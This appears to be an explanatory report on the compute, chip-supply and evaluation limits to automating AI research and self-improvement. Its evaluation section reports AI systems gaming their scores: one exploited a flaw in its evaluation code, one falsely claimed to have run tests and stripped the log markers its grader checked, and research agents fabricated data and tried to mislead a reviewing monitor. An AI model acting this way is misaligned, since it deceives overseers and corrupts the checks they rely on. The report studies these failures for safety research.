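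Scale-dependent improvements also make it harder to forecast from past progress. Suppose researchers discover mixture of experts and their company then trains models with a thousand times more compute. The fourfold gain will look like the result of research, though most of it came from the additional chips. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from scaling up a handful of such changes. The same discoveries would have helped less on a fixed stock of chips.

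Davidson accepts the point but expects the error to be small, because AI companies probably compare their new methods with recent ones. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Using the 2025 methods to match the new model would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

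With these numbers, the corrected growth rate is about a quarter lower. That would matter if the case for an explosion were already marginal. Davidson is also guessing about how AI companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show how large the correction is.

### Compute and the acceleration at Anthropic

The formula can also help interpret METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Cotra inferred from this estimate that research labour had sped up roughly tenfold, assuming the Cobb–Douglas case, where ρ is 0. On that assumption, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

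Stronger complementarity would require a larger speed-up of labour. With ρ at −0.2, labour would have to become about 4.5 to 12 times faster to make methods improve three times as fast. With ρ at −0.4, the range would be about 5 to 22 times. With ρ at −1, no speed-up of labour alone would be enough.

Staff at Anthropic report a twelvefold gain, but this doesn't show which value of ρ is right, because twelve times the labour would produce an acceleration within Cotra's range, or a little above it, for any ρ between −0.4 and 0.

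All of this assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When AI reduces the work of coming up with ideas and coding them, the company has more ideas worth testing, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. Anthropic would therefore have had a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI.

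Tadepalli uses an equation from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that 55% by the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives AI a 44% share, and Tadepalli puts it below half.

The difference also affects how much faster the researchers must have become. In this equation, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 3 times if compute triples too.

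METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this doesn't rebut Tadepalli's argument, because a company can expand its experiments without training larger models. The argument is weaker on the size of the increase. A company might not triple its experiment compute if additional chips cost more than earlier ones, or if it had to take them away from paying customers.

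The phrase "due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because its AI researchers could make use of it, then AI in one sense caused the whole acceleration. But to judge the ceiling, we need to know how much of the acceleration would have happened without the additional chips, and Tadepalli's division is more informative about that. It suggests that a limit on experiment compute would have slowed Anthropic considerably, which Tadepalli takes as a reason to favour regulation that restricts such compute.

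A December 2026 account by Anthropic's chief science officer supports part of each side. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

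In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification that the figure includes post-training. Another user pointed out in reply that the figure covers only most of the models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos, may have used more.

The two halves of Kaplan's account are consistent if companies need compute largely to discover better methods. Modest final training runs show that a model can improve without a matching increase in training compute, though researchers may still have needed many experiments to find the improvements. But if frontier training runs stay fairly small while a company's stock of chips grows, the company can run more experiments close to that size. That would make the tighter of Whitfill and Wu's two bottlenecks less severe than it looked in their data, which end in 2024.

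### Experiments that have to wait for one another

More chips would not remove every delay. In the formula above, doubling both labour and compute always doubles the speed of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research doesn't work like this. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much, but two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one team would have alone.

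More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". A system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. The effective amount of research is then the smaller of the research inputs a company has and the amount this technology lets it use.

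Adding chips doesn't always shorten a research project, because some experiments depend on the results of others. Suppose a line of research takes ten rounds, each round takes two weeks, and researchers can't plan a round until they have seen the last one's results. The work takes twenty weeks. With a thousand times as many chips, they could try a thousand variations in every round and would probably learn more from each round, but the work would still take twenty weeks. To finish sooner, they would need faster chips, shorter experiments or a way to skip rounds.

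Trying every possibility at once would not work either. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each of which could take only two values. Storing all the possible versions with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The other difficulty is coordination. A million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising directions. In some ways this should be easier for them than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share their records. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers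 may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though today's are much less varied.

How much this slows research depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. If the technology keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, research doesn't slow. If it falls behind, progress accelerates more slowly, and if it falls far enough behind, progress may settle at a faster but steady rate.

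Trammell thinks automation will probably still produce an explosion, but points out that hardly anyone has studied this. One could give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see when additional agents start to duplicate each other's work. But more intelligent agents, not just more of them, could speed up research in ways this test would miss.

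### Does a shortage of chips create a need for people?

The argument for a ceiling applies whether humans or AIs do the thinking. For the case where an AI can fully replace a human researcher, Whitfill and Wu define cognitive labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the company's chips can run. The ceiling stays the same if the number of humans is zero, because adding people would not make the chips any faster.

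Human researchers have one advantage when chips are scarce, because their thinking doesn't use any. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't also run an experiment. A company short of compute might therefore keep human researchers even after AI could do their work equally well. People would still be useful in that case, but research could go on without them.

There may be other reasons to keep people involved. Kaplan, for example, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but the reason given is uncertainty about alignment, which more chips would not change. Scarce compute also makes it more important to choose the right experiments, so if people choose better than AI systems do, a shortage of chips makes their judgement more valuable. This need for people would come from the AI systems' poorer judgement, and it would disappear if that judgement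 improved, even without more chips.

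## Chips, electricity and data centres

Ending a chip shortage takes a lot of human work, although the shortage doesn't create more work for people in AI research itself. Before a new chip can run an experiment, engineers have to design it, one factory has to make it, another has to join it to its memory, and builders and electricians have to prepare a data centre for it. People also have to fund the work and approve the site.

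### Making the chips

Designing a chip is mostly intellectual work, done by companies such as Nvidia and Google. They send the finished design to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Machines in its factories (fabs) build up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon (wafers) over several months. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of very fast memory, mostly using a TSMC method called CoWoS.

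All of this was in short supply in late 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that capacity was short in the third quarter for both of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes and for packaging, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

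By October, TSMC expected chip supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. This forecast took into account whether customers would have the money and electricity to use the chips, which TSMC had sent teams to the United States to check. Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow in the longer run, because customers keep raising their orders while TSMC expands, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

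TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only about 5–9% a year, and at 7% it would take ten years to double. The supply of AI chips has grown much faster, presumably because each generation of chips provides more computing power per wafer and because capacity has shifted to AI from other products. That shift is nearing its limit. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, so shifting all the rest to it would expand it by less than half. After that, producing more wafers for AI would require more fabs.

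TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. It announced one of them, a fab in the city of Tainan, in October 2026 and expects production there in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona fab is complete and workers are installing the machines, but production will start only in the third quarter of 2027. The machines are also scarce, with waits of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

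The memory shortage may outlast the others. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest maker of memory chips, thinks it could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) describes the company as sold out through 2029, which presumably includes demand not yet under such contracts. SK Hynix kept about 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter, so buyers are evidently paying very high prices.

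### Power, permits and money

A data centre can be built quickly if its owner starts with an existing building. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that Elon Musk's company xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. xAI had taken over an empty factory and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The project's speed also depended partly on how much the local authority would allow. Local groups objected that the turbines had no permits, and in July 2025 the county health department approved 15 of them.

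A company that began planning a large gas-powered data centre in 2026 could not count on a new turbine from GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, before the end of the decade. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, up from 100 three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Its backlog and reservations together were 62 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). Data centres are only some of the buyers, and developers can also look for grid power or smaller generators.

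Each of these investments is also a bet on demand several years ahead. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company could not buy a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year in 2027 because it would go bankrupt if growth came a year late. Suppliers face the same risk. SK Hynix reported record profits in October, yet its shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. Better AI might forecast demand more accurately, but lenders and shareholders would still have to believe the forecasts.

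### Three loops

AI could in principle speed up its own development at several points in this chain. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ greatly in how long one cycle takes and how much physical work it requires.

| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one cycle | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the tools around a model | About 3 months to train a new model, much less for post-training | Keeping existing data centres running |
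| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months | Laboratory tests, refitting factories, making and installing the new chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years | Mining, transport, building and running factories |

A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but one batch adds little to the existing stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. If the stock of chips doubles at that rate, making as many new chips as already exist takes about a year.

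They expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology and finally chip production. Chip technology comes after software because much of the research depends on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices and that AI companies don't have in their data, and because testing an idea means making something physical. Production comes last because it takes robots as well as reasoning.

Davidson and colleagues think the loops with the most physical work are the most likely to keep accelerating once AI runs them. They give the software loop about a 50% chance of doing so by itself, chip technology 65% and chip production 80%. Software improvements get harder to find, whereas twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories and robots. These estimates leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation, and they assume that AI and robots already do the work, so they can't show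 that AI will reach that point.

So far, AI has contributed modest improvements to chips and data centres. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes programs and automatic tests select among them. The system found a better way of assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%, and simplified a circuit planned for an upcoming Google AI chip. Google's engineers had already heavily optimised all of these.

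For a company of Google's size, 0.7% is a great many chips, but a stock of chips that doubles every year grows by that much in less than four days. To replace the construction of new data centres, AI would have to keep finding savings like this about twice a week. Faster code is also part of the software loop, so only the new circuit is an example of AI improving the chip itself, and Google still needed a foundry to make it.

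### Keeping a training run going

Chips break down in use. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software detected the other failures and restarted the run from a saved copy.

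Even in 2024, supervising the hardware during a run hardly required people, but repairing it did. An AI agent can identify a faulty chip, order a replacement and dispute the warranty with the supplier, but a technician has to open the machine. Large runs also involve electric utilities. Meta found that when thousands of chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid.

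Research on existing chips would probably not stop within weeks if technicians left, but a data centre needs them to keep running for years. If each of the 419 interruptions had permanently disabled one chip, Meta's cluster would have lost about 2.6% of its chips in 54 days, or around 17% in a year. Most faults do less damage than that because a restart fixes them, though a failed power supply or cooling pump could put far more chips out of use.

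### Who gets the computing power

Within an AI company, research competes for chips with paying customers and with the next large training run. In Interconnects, Lambert describes companies as constantly raising money, turning it into computing power, earning revenue from that power and spending heavily on research, with the leadership deciding which bets to fund. He does not think this currently slows progress much, since the improvements that AI agents now make on their own use less than $1 million of computing a day. A company can approve budgets of that size far more freely than billions of dollars.

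The same kind of decision comes up further along the supply chain. TSMC's customers compete for its output, and Amazon's chip division recently obtained a larger share of one of the scarce processes, according to Chen. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC is also discussing cooperation with Terafab, Musk's chip-making project in Texas. Wei has insisted that TSMC must operate any factory the two share.

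People make these choices because they own the companies or answer to those who do. An AI system might allocate chips better than a chief executive, and a board might let it. But greater ability would not by itself give the system control of the budget, so it could still need human permission even if it no longer needed human skill.

### Getting around the supply chain

These constraints may not matter much if software can improve far enough on the chips companies already have. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what would happen after AI became able to replace every human researcher at an AI company, with computing power held constant. It gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years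 of progress in that time. TSMC's new fab in Tainan will take more than a year to go from announcement to production. If Forethought is right, the slow supply chain would not prevent a software explosion and could only limit what comes after it.

The estimate depends on assumptions that favour this result. The model leaves out any pause for people to understand or check the new systems, and it treats labour and experiment compute as Cobb–Douglas inputs, which rules out a hard ceiling from scarce experiments. The estimate also depends on how far software is from its limits. Forethought assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion, and acknowledges that much of this range is guesswork. Even so, a delay in building fabs is a weak reason to think progress on existing chips must be slow.

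Capable AI might increase the number of chips by directing human workers. Technologik imagines an AI research lab that pays an AI agent to build a data centre. That agent pays another to mine the copper and steel, and no human customer is involved. Human electricians could work for such a system much as they now work for a contractor. AI development would then still need human manual labour, but not human researchers or managers. Technologik expects the system to run much slower than software because it would still be tied to property law, power grids and regulators. The workers and officials could also refuse to cooperate, as long as nothing could replace them.

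It is much less clear whether robots could replace these workers. Fabs are already highly automated, with overhead carriers moving wafers between machines, but they are clean, standardised buildings designed around those machines. A construction site changes every day, and a mine or a failed cooling system is even harder to standardise. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that robotics had been a relatively slow area of AI. In late 2026 the wait is still months for equipment and years for fabs, which doesn't suggest that robots have transformed this work since then. A new fab or data centre built with far fewer workers, or a large cluster that ran for a year without technicians, would be good evidence that they had.

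## Evaluation: how to tell that a change is an improvement

More chips let a company run more experiments, but the experiments help only if there is a way to tell which changes made the model better. In an ordinary laboratory, researchers judge this from the results. An automated loop relies on a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output is right, such as a set of tests or a second model. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues observe that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement. They conclude that the quality of this signal limits how much the loop can improve the model.

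Sceptics argue that the need for evaluation will keep AI research dependent on people. A system improves by keeping good changes and dropping bad ones, so it needs a verifier to tell them apart. Reliable automatic verifiers exist for much of mathematics and programming, but not for questions such as whether a safety argument holds. People are the best judges of those questions, they argue, so the research has to pause for human judgement. Few dispute the need for a verifier. It is less clear how much of AI research automatic verifiers can cover, and whether people judge the rest well enough to justify the delay.

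### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank signals by how far a loop can rely on them. The table follows their order and places rubrics, which they describe as a middle ground, above model judges.

| Signal | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step | Whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove |
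| Tests | A program passes if it gives the expected output for 50 chosen inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
| Rubric | A grader checks a research report against a list, such as whether it states the number of runs | Faults that the list leaves out |
| Model judge | A language model reads two answers and picks the better one | Mistakes that the judge would also make |
| A model's opinion of itself | A model keeps the answer it is most confident in | Mistakes it makes confidently |

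The weaker signals cover more kinds of work. A language model can rate anything, including a literature review, which Lean can't check, but its ratings may be unreliable. Research cited in the survey found that model judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers.

Self-improving systems have made the most progress where evaluation signals are strongest, as in mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and those subjects have other advantages, such as plenty of training data. Still, the pattern is to be expected, because much of the recent gain in those subjects came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program does the scoring. Salvaggio, who explains this, argues that such progress doesn't show that models are getting better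 at everything else they would need to improve themselves.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes the stronger claim that self-improvement can enter only domains that can be checked, and that a system's ability determines only whether entering them is worthwhile. This boundary need not be permanent, and the paper recommends building more verifiers to widen self-improvement.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

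A person who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. A model in the same position can improve by producing many answers, keeping those that pass the check and training on them.

Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a formal definition. Let a model f produce answers and a verifier g score them, and give the high-scoring answers more weight. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

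gap(f, g) = quality of f's answers weighted by g − quality of f's answers

If the gap is zero, the verifier adds nothing the model could learn from. The definition also covers a model that checks its own work, in which case f and g are the same. For the model to improve, its answers have to vary so that there is something to choose between, the verifier has to be informative, and training has to carry the quality of the selected answers over into the model.

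Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers right and its verifier accepts all 20. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the 80 wrong answers, it lets through 24 errors, and only 45% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 5% of the wrong answers, it lets through 4 errors, and 83% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between accuracy before and after filtering is about 0.25 with the first verifier and 0.63 with the second, though the model is the same.

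In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This explains why a verifier that works well today may fail on harder problems. If the model is right only 1% of the time, only 17% of the answers accepted by the verifier that lets through 5% of wrong answers are right. To get back to 83%, the verifier could accept no more than about one wrong answer in 500. A loop that keeps moving to harder problems therefore needs a better and better verifier, even if the answers get no harder to check.

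Problems can also be too easy for a verifier to help much. Song and colleagues point out that if a model is already right 99% of the time, even a perfect verifier can raise its accuracy by only one percentage point, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

Models also need a certain level of ability to check their own work. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested models on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters improved itself on puzzles with two or three people, but could not progress to six or eight without access to the correct answers. A model with 1 billion parameters often changed right solutions into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion or more came closer to what they could achieve with reliable outside feedback. Other studies have found that models with as few as 1.5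 billion parameters can improve themselves, so there is no fixed threshold. But if bigger models check better, a small model's failure to check its own work is poor evidence of a lasting limit.

### What a strong verifier permits

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including one that only five contestants had solved. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. It trained by trying to prove or disprove a great many statements and learned from each proof that Lean accepted, so nobody had to check the proofs by hand.

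With a strong enough verifier, people can accept a proof that none of them has read. They still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, but for a long proof this takes far less reading than the proof itself.

Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it can't help researchers choose between a clear proof and an obscure one.

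People still translated the Olympiad problems into formal language by hand before AlphaProof began. AI researchers also rarely have a theorem to prove, and no proof checker can confirm that a new mixture of training data makes a better assistant.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something much closer to ordinary AI research. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

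Much of the design was meant to stop the agents from raising their scores without fixing the fault. The agents never saw the test questions. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the separate benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% that an ordinary average would give. The evaluation rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. A second copy of Claude checked the code for rule violations, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing one further benchmark.

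For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains mostly persisted when an auditing program held simulated conversations with the models, and when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The experiment also included 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. On each of the seven faults their ideas covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates how good the method is because some attempts score well by luck. The comparison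 shows that agents can find good methods by trying many of them when evaluation is fast and takes few resources, but not that they have better ideas than people.

Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, so human guidance about where to begin seems to have added little for this sort of problem, which has a trustworthy score and half-hour experiments. But people had chosen the faults and validated the benchmarks. The researchers suggest that people should decide how to measure a fault, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

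In an experiment closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours reducing all ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on the audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. Sonnet was trying to raise this same audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks.

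### Proxies and reward hacking

A benchmark for deception is only a proxy for the honesty that developers want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ordinary attempts that score well on the proxy usually meet the goal too, but a system that searches hard for high scores will also find unusual attempts that score well without meeting it.

This makes the arithmetic above too optimistic. A verifier may accept only 5% of the wrong answers that a model happens to give, but a model trained to get its answers accepted will learn to give more of those. Chen and colleagues cite research that measured this effect for learned judges. As a model was optimised for the judge's score, the true quality of its answers first rose and then fell.

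A system is reward hacking when it scores well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. Two well-known cases from 2025 come from automated AI research.

In February of that year, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote small programs for Nvidia chips and was supposed to make common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders ran the code and found that one program, listed as about 150 times faster, was three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

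The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana and the University of British Columbia presented in May 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well on benchmarks. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. But it sometimes reported running tests that it had not run. The researchers asked it to fix this problem and scored it with a program that looked for markers in its logs. One version removed the markers, against instructions, and got a perfect score without fixing the problem. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the code, since the system kept a record of every change.

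People caught the cheating in both cases by rerunning code and reading records, which AI can also do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude to check all 1,601 of their agents' attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and it found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

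The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and nobody knows how much it missed. The agents and the monitor were copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a system optimizing harder for its score might tamper with the evaluation.

One system has detected a failing proxy without human help. A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training of a mid-sized model by itself, reached record scores on its own development metric while its results on an external measure did not change. According to Chen and colleagues, it then changed its search to treat a high score on the misleading metric as evidence against a candidate. This weakens the argument that only a person can detect when a measure has failed, although the system could do so only because it had a second measure that had not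 failed in the same way.

Without such a measure, errors can last a long time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on an agent that rewrites both itself and its improvement procedure. Researchers added tasks to its benchmark that rewarded skipping a standard security check on websites. The agent added a permanent instruction to skip the check, and later versions inherited it. These versions wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

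Pressure to produce a result can also corrupt the evidence a verifier sees. Chen and colleagues report a test of seven leading models in which the honest response was to admit that a task could not be done. The models failed 34% of the time overall. When data were missing, all seven made some up and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Softening the instruction to finish sharply reduced the undisclosed cases, but the models still invented data. A judge that reads only the finished report could easily accept a result based on invented data.

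### Benchmarks wear out

Even a sound benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because its questions may leak into training data or models may become too good for it. The second has happened to METR's time horizon, one of the most closely watched measures in the field. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

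In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. This shortage soon made its estimates less precise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could therefore have been hardly better than its predecessor, which managed about five hours, or able to do more than a week's work.

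METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid the researchers in its experiment, that would cost $480,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If models keep improving at the present rate, the new tasks may also become too easy for them within a year or so.

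In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also "getting harder to measure". In one new task, models designed an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the result. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

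The same update rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of their evaluations was useful, unless an evaluation can meet METR's bar without being useful. Either way, the models have improved at one of the tasks that sceptics expect people will still have to do. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to score these tasks, so there will be fewer scores and more disagreement about them.

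Measuring tasks by how long they take humans adds to the uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could also be affected if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that can't be tested with the available data.

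So researchers can know fairly well how fast a score is growing without knowing what the score means. That may be enough for a loop that only has to choose the better of two models, but it doesn't show whether the chosen model can do real research.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those companies measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general index of capability into time horizons. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original set.

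### Can AI write the verifiers?

One reply is that AI can build verifiers too. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that it will have to, because fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and human evaluation can't keep up with a rapidly improving system. They add that once models match people in a subject, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve them.

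Not much of this had happened by late 2026. *Veritas* (2026) points out that in all the working self-improvement systems it considers, the verifier is a program that existed before the loop began, such as a benchmark's tests. It tries to generate reliable verifiers for new tasks, and finds that their quality depends on both the model and the software around it. This is difficult partly because a verifier has access only to the files and other evidence that the agent leaves behind, not to everything the agent saw while it worked.

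The verifiers generated in *Veritas* erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which is usually better than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier in the earlier example rejects half of the right answers but accepts only 1% of the wrong ones, about 93% of the answers it accepts are right. The loop can make up for the lost answers with more attempts, though this takes more computing power. But if the verifier tends to reject unusual solutions, more attempts won't help, and the loop may miss the ideas that would have improved it most.

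Having a model write tests for its own code is riskier. A model that misunderstands a task may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test, and the program will pass. Some systems improve the tests and the code together, so that each exposes mistakes in the other. Chen and colleagues found at least five independent lines of work in 2026 that improve the evaluator along with the system it evaluates. They consider it an open question whether this avoids the problem, which is most serious when a model trains on its own judgments.

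A system that can change its verifier can raise its score by making the test easier. As Pu and colleagues note, a higher score may then reflect only a change in what the system measures. To prevent this, *MetaRSI / RSI2* proposes that the system may improve the signals it uses from day to day but must not be able to alter the final evaluation, its tasks or the rule for releasing a new version. The hidden benchmark in Anthropic's experiment worked in much the same way.

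At present, people choose which faults matter, decide whether a benchmark measures them and replace it when it is no longer useful. They also handle problems that have no benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list new and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, since their agents would have nothing to optimise. They suggest training a model to predict such failures, or having AI turn a few examples of a new fault into an evaluation. If this works, people will do less of the evaluation work too.

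People can also misjudge results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on AI safety includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, where people and AI agents may miss the same systematic errors. A company could then become wrongly confident that its next model was safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive anyone. Requiring a person to approve each result would slow this research down without necessarily making it more reliable. Where people are poor judges, better AI judges might do more good than human approval.

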